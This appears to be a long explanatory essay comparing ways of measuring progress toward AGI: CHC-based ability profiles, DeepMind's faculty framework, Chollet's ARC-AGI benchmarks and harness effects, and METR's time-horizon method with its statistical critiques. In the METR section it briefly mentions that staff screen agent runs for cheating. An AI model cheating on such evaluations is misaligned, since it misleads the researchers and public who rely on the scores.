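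The two lists overlap, but they divide the mind differently. Burnell and colleagues separate learning from memory, so a system that takes in a new fact and later loses it has failed at memory, not learning. They count forgetting as an ability, since a system needs to discard information that is wrong or out of date. They leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and propose measuring it separately. The CHC-based score includes speed, so a company might gain points just by installing faster chips.

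The larger difference is the comparison with people. Burnell and colleagues write that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lacked robust comparisons with human performance. In their procedure, testers first give the AI system a range of tasks for each faculty. The questions have never been public, and an independent party checks the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

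A system below the median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, but most people in the sample would not meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be larger, though still a minority.

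The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat internet search as another contortion that hides a model's unreliable recall. Burnell and colleagues would rather test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work and customers use the complete product. They admit that this creates problems. For example, a history quiz does not measure a system's memory if the system can look up the events online. They leave testers to decide such cases individually, provided that people get the same tools.

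The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests did not yet exist. The gaps were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced the paper, it also launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties.

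The results came out on 1 June. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes the thinking behind the entry that won a prize for executive functions. The nocode.tech article, an opinion piece, also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI had obviously written another winning entry. The test in that entry might work even if an AI wrote it. But a prize does not replace the independent checks and human samples that Burnell and colleagues call for.

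### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

The score and the framework both rely on research into people, and CHC theory describes how scores vary between people. A short test can indicate a broad ability in people because those who do well on the skills it samples tend to do well on many others, but this may not be true of machines.

GPT-5's profile departs from the human pattern, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person who retained nothing from one day to the next could never have learned calculus, so a person's good mathematics result is also evidence that they can retain what they study. GPT-5 learned its mathematics in training, before anyone used it, so its result is no evidence of whether it can remember a conversation from yesterday.

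Tests of working memory raise a similar problem. Repeating a list of numbers backwards is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind at once. A language model has the whole list in its input while it answers, so the task is more like reading from a sheet of paper. GPT-4 earned full marks for working memory with text but none for on-the-spot reasoning, even though the two are closely connected in people.

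Some evidence suggests that abilities are related in machines too. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared the results of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that their capabilities were interrelated. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that this does not establish that CHC's particular divisions apply to models, or that later systems will show the same pattern. The correlations may also arise because models trained with more computing power tend to do better on many tests. A comparison of large and small models would then show related scores even if the abilities were largely unrelated within each model.

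*When benchmark inferences do not compose* also describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Sexism and racism are attitudes rather than mental abilities, so the result does not directly discredit tests of reasoning or memory. But it shows that a test can give fairly consistent results for machines and still rank them wrongly.

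IQ tests have a long record of use with people, but researchers would still need new evidence that they measure the same ability in AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes this kind of evidence from a standardised procedure, which IQ tests already have and which lets different testers give a test in the same way. The designers of the AI test also chose its weights and adapted each task, and a century of research on humans does not support those choices.

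Supporters of the approach can reasonably reply that Hendrycks and colleagues set out to check narrow abilities directly rather than infer a system's whole mind from a few questions. They did this partly because a model might otherwise pass a general test by an unusual route. Humans are also the only known example of general intelligence, so a list of human mental abilities is a sensible place to look for gaps. The profile will show whether a machine has some abilities but lacks others that accompany them in people.

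Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. They think some human faculties will likely prove irrelevant to machines, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that their list does not cover. They have good theoretical reasons to think each faculty matters in practice (a system that cannot plan, for example, will struggle with long tasks), but they acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

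The reply is more convincing for failures than for successes. An assistant that cannot recall yesterday's conversation has a gap that matters to its users, whether or not "long-term memory storage" is a natural category for machines. But when a person solves a few unfamiliar puzzles, a tester can reasonably expect them to cope with others. With a machine, the tester needs separate evidence that success carries over, or has to test it on the other tasks too. The 57% is therefore better understood as a count of the listed abilities GPT-5 had than as a measure of how much general intelligence it had.

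Dhar and colleagues would give up the idea of an underlying intelligence and measure only how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks. They note that people do not necessarily prefer to use the models that score higher on ARC puzzles. Their approach avoids the doubtful inference from test scores to a hidden ability, but a user cannot tell from an average over many tasks whether the system will manage a particular task that nobody has tried. Knowing how well the system learns would help, and some researchers make this central to their definition of intelligence.

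## Should a system be judged by how quickly it learns something new?

Some researchers treat intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, rather than the skills a system already has. For example, two systems might translate French equally well, but only one of them might be able to learn a language that is new to both.

### Success in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter put a broad version of this idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and measured it as:

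Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, such as a maze or a card game, returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate it. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

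The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about one in a million, so simple environments count for far more. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to find out by acting, so it may miss rewards while it is learning.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the list of environments is infinite and no procedure can find K for all of them. To be sure that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those keep running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Researchers can approximate the measure with a sample of environments and a time limit, though the weights then depend on the programming language they use to measure length.

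The measure also does not account for where an agent's ability came from. If a designer built in the solutions to the simplest environments, the agent could score well without learning much.

### Skill that data can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet made the source of a skill part of the definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalisation. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice or data it gets along the way. Generalisation is difficult when the situations in the test differ a lot from those the system practised on. In simplified form, the contribution of each task is:

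(skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two people who start with no useful knowledge learn to play a piano piece equally well, one after five lessons and the other after 500. The quicker learner scores 100 times higher.

Chollet argues against measuring skill alone because anyone with unlimited training data can produce as much skill as they like. If a company stored a good move for practically every position in a game, a program that looked up those moves would play superbly, but it would be useless after a small change to the rules. Its skill would reflect the company's effort in collecting the moves. Built-in knowledge has the same effect, since a programmer who writes winning strategies into the software has done the learning for it.

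A firm that needs good translations has little reason to care how the system learned to translate. Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will do on a job it has never seen. But the definition is hard to apply directly, because the full version relies on the lengths of shortest programs and outsiders rarely know what data a company used for training. Chollet therefore designed a test in which every participant should start with about the same relevant knowledge.

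### From puzzles to games

That test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry.

Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles for years. Chollet reported that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the puzzles used for scoring were private.

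The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. An average puzzle took people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier set. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

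Some of that progress may be what Chollet had warned about, where more training data raises a system's skill without improving its ability to learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, explains that a developer could generate similar puzzles with a model, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions never mentioned ARC or its colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training, but it does not show how much of the score came from that exposure.

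ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games that have no instructions. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a key, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers published only 25 games and made the other 110 different and harder, so that practising on the published ones would help less.

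The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game. The designers considered a game for the final set only if at least two players finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

### Scoring one level

A player's score depends on the number of actions taken, following the rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*:

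level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. Suppose ten people try a game and five finish level 4, in 14, 18, 24, 31 and 60 actions. The baseline is 24. An AI system that takes 40 actions scores (24 ÷ 40)² = 0.36, or 36%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the fourth counts for 4/15 of the total, so this result adds 9.6 percentage points to the system's score for the game.

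Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level but always needed three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%. No level score can exceed 115%, which limits the benefit of a lucky shortcut, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

Many people would also score low under the same rule. In the invented example, the person who took 60 actions would score 16%, and the five who never finished the level would score zero. The average for all ten would be about 41%.

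Only actions that affect the game count. A system can reason for as long as its budget allows, write notes or test plans internally without penalty. The rule also doesn't account for what the system learned in training. It therefore measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, which is only part of what Chollet's definition covers.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly.

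| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% (inferred) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

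Between moves, the standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its notes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long sessions.

Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal also gives Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%, the highest score on the standard harness. ARC Prize's results list does not show which harness produced Fable's 97.7% or Carbon's 99.1%. Both are well above 81.2%, so they almost certainly came from the adapter.

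Astra also learned the games with little trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need substantially more exploration than people even once they could win, and acknowledged that it had been wrong about the leading models.

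People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### What the two harnesses measure

Astra's weights, the numbers set during training, were the same in both tests, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% measures how much its performance depended on the software that managed its memory.

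OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers noticed that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. After the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

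Keeping the reasoning can hardly explain all of Astra's gain from the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", which should have left little private reasoning to keep, Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. Better handling of long sessions probably explains much of that difference.

A fair comparison of GPT-5.6 and Astra has to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

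The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, while a model on the standard harness keeps little between moves except what it wrote down. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and it now publishes both scores.

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with no change to its weights. But the public games are easier, and the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

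A harness built around known games may not help with others. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a Duke University harness whose designers had worked with three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the model scored 0% on a different game with or without the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them, but not a harness custom-made for the benchmark. This follows from the 2019 definition, because the designer of a custom harness has done some of the learning.

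### Strong on puzzles, weak on games

Several models that solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles score only a few percent on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

These figures exaggerate the contrast because the two benchmarks are scored differently. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles solved, while an ARC-AGI-3 score also falls with every wasted action. The harness also explains part of the gap, at least for GPT-5.6, but that model still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with OpenAI's improved settings.

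The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the tasks. A puzzle supplies all the evidence at once, but a game player must decide what to try, notice what changed and guess the aim. Heavy practice on similar puzzles would also raise the ARC-AGI-2 scores without helping much with the games. The published scores cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

A less powerful model can do well if people build enough around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, that scored 75.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using a single graphics processor. The agent tested its guesses with short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in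 those files or its current input. The score came from many design and training choices, so it is good evidence of what engineers can achieve with an open model but weaker evidence of what the model could learn without that work.

Frieder's agent also shows that a system can learn a game without any lasting change to the model. ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning within one game and does not test whether a player remembers it the following week. A system could therefore get a perfect score and still get a zero for long-term memory storage, the score Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5.

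### Does each new version move the goal?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra matched people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize did not call it an AGI. It explained that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas real problems are often open-ended. It had also said when it launched the benchmark that a saturated score would not prove AGI.

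Other results support that caution. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Astra 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same score as the model it replaced. An index made up largely of familiar kinds of task might miss an improvement in learning, but an equally large improvement in general ability would probably have raised the score.

ARC Prize treated low scores as decisive but not high ones, which is consistent, although sceptics could object to it. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released while models were still failing, the foundation announced that AGI had not arrived and called the human results "the receipt". Similarly, failing a driving theory test is a good reason to keep someone off the road, even though passing it does not show that they can drive.

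The low scores were weaker evidence than they looked, because the harness discarded the models' reasoning and the human figure overstated how well most people do. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In its data for the public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes a similar point about the earlier puzzles, on which average human performance was at most 53%.

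The forum post *momom2's Shortform* goes further and calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. That is too harsh, since the average person still scored far higher than every model in March. But the comparison matched the best results from a whole panel of people against single models, which roughly doubled the human score.

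ARC Prize ran a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in July and August 2025, when no verified commercial model had reached even 40% on ARC-AGI-2. That timing doesn't fit the charge that it makes the test harder whenever AI gets close to passing. The underlying definition has also stayed much the same since 2019. Each version tested more of what that definition covers, and people plainly learn to explore an unfamiliar place to find out what to do.

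Still, a low score on a new version shows that a gap remains, but not how large it is. ARC Prize designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so a low score at launch is almost guaranteed. How long each gap lasts is more informative. AI systems took five years to score above 85% on the original puzzles, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. Heavier investment may explain some of the acceleration, but one would expect the same pattern if simple tasks that people learn easily and machines do not were becoming harder to find.

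The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may be a bigger change. Faisal reports that it is planned for early 2027 and will target an "invention gap" by asking systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize accepts that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and cites the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. ARC-AGI-4 will still test the gap that Chollet described if ordinary people can do the new tasks at first sight. But if only exceptional inventors can do them, ARC Prize will be comparing AI with a much stricter standard than people in general, and a low score would no longer show that a system learns less well than a typical person.

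All three existing versions of ARC-AGI also consist of short tasks. Most people who tried an ARC-AGI-3 game won or gave up within ten minutes, while much of the work people want to give AI systems takes hours or weeks.

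## How long a task can it finish without help?

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together. The paper of the same name (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A result in minutes or hours is easier to picture than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, but it is also easy to misread.

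### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR's researchers start by choosing tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its measurements. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. The suite METR used for the first part of 2026 had 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to projects of up to 30 hours.

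The researchers then hire professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and time them on the tasks. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and are asked to work as quickly as possible. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Each task typically had about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate.

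Next, the agent attempts each task six times, with limits on how long it can run and how much text it can produce. METR's staff choose and adjust the harness beforehand using separate practice tasks, and afterwards look for runs in which the agent cheated.

Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes people time *t*. The fraction *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, which are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from five minutes to ten has the same effect as going from five hours to ten. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that many variations on one problem do not dominate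 the fit.

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

### An agent with a 12-hour horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The first figure is realistic, since *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These two points are enough to work out the whole curve.

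At 50%, the logarithm of the odds is 0. At 80%, it is ln 4, or about 1.386. Twelve hours is 720 minutes, which is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings. The slope is therefore:

β = 1.386 ÷ 3.36 ≈ 0.41 per doubling

In other words, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.94. Dividing that by the slope gives 7.14 doublings, so the 95% horizon is:

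720 ÷ 2^7.14 ≈ 5 minutes

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 123 hours | 20% |

The 95% figure is extrapolated rather than measured. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit an agent's results on short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) notes that an agent could lower its 80% horizon by getting better at very hard tasks. Better results on long tasks flatten the curve, which can lower the predicted success rate on short tasks even though the agent does no worse on them.

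The result also depends on the type of curve fitted. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with exponential decay, which assumes that an agent runs roughly the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But an exponential curve that predicts 50% success on 12-hour tasks predicts 80% on tasks of nearly four hours and 95% on tasks of about 53 minutes, and that 95% horizon is ten times the logistic one. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

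METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would be about 19 seconds on the curve above. To measure one accurately, it would need many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method could also change the answer considerably. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since both come from the same two-parameter curve.

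### What the horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. Debugging a complex system is a good example of a long task, because each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. By contrast, 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a manager could divide them among 1,000 workers.

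METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge, as a freelancer or new employee would. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so the horizon also doesn't describe what an experienced employee can do in the same time.

Most of the tasks also come from three technical fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between the two on tasks that involved understanding videos. Even within software, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed their work as a whole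 instead of relying on automatic checks.

The 50% figure can also be misleading, because an agent may consistently complete some tasks near its horizon and consistently fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

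### From one hour to a working week

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, had a horizon of about an hour.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the tasks, most of which had taken people eight hours or less, soon started becoming too easy for models. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that took eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take.

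| Model | Original suite, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The ranges in the table are confidence intervals. Each new estimate falls within the old interval, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so growth looked faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had added 73 tasks, updated 53 and removed 15, so more than half of the new suite was new or altered. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since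 2023 by a fifth, even though the two trends covered mostly the same models.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this mattered far less than the choice of harness did on ARC-AGI-3. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

The January figures for the most recent models are probably slightly too high. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR 2026, note on modelling assumptions).

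A larger problem was that the best models failed too few tasks. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that are clearly too hard for the agent as well as tasks it can do. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes that wide range to the benchmark being nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

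METR published a new version on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The leading models' horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

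That is fast even to people who follow these measurements closely. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours, about a working week. The long-run trend alone implied slightly less than 20 hours. But the prediction was about the older tasks, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the latest figure probably can't be more precise than "about a week".

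### How much do the figures depend on the method?

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, relaxed that assumption by replacing log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve that could rise steeply, gently or not at all. They fitted the curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

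They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by predicting results on families of tasks left out when fitting the curve. It did better than a refined version of METR's formula on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were almost the same, so the correction changes earlier estimates more than the latest ones they studied.

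They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two sets of results were almost identical. This suggests METR's figures track the systems' relative ability well, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warn that difficulty might level off again, or rise more sharply, on tasks longer than those they studied. METR's November update extended the measurements into that range.

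METR's original analysis treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from only a few attempts or an expert's guess. A second re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for the uncertainty in these times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

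The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. If a typical engineer could finish every task in half the time METR's contractors took, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up, the task counts as three hours long, although it is probably harder than that. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

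METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could bias the doubling time as well. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easier ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

A forum commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR probably underestimates how quickly models are approaching human performance, because it requires the same success rate at every task length. If people also succeed less often on longer tasks, an agent could match them at a given length even if its success rate is below 50%. The commenter accepts that horizon estimates are quite sensitive to the human baselines and that METR needs better ones.

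### Tasks that a program cannot check

All the horizons described so far were measured on tasks with a clear right answer or test of success. Models may be especially good at these tasks because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result at once. It is harder to use when success is difficult to define or takes months to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

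For its November update, METR therefore included some tasks from AI research that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

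The evaluation designs had improved, however. METR called the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar was presumably lower than the standard for work METR would use.

These results are evidence of a gap, but they are a poor measure of its size. There were only a few judgement tasks, and the evaluation-design scores depended on the opinions of METR's own staff. It would also help to know how many human researchers' designs would satisfy the same staff, since the models' failure would mean less if most people failed too. A verdict such as "borderline above the bar" has no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

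METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the reliability measures described earlier, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. OpenAI reported a similar gap that week, saying its models did worse on the real tasks its employees gave them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

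## Can it do the work that people are paid to do?

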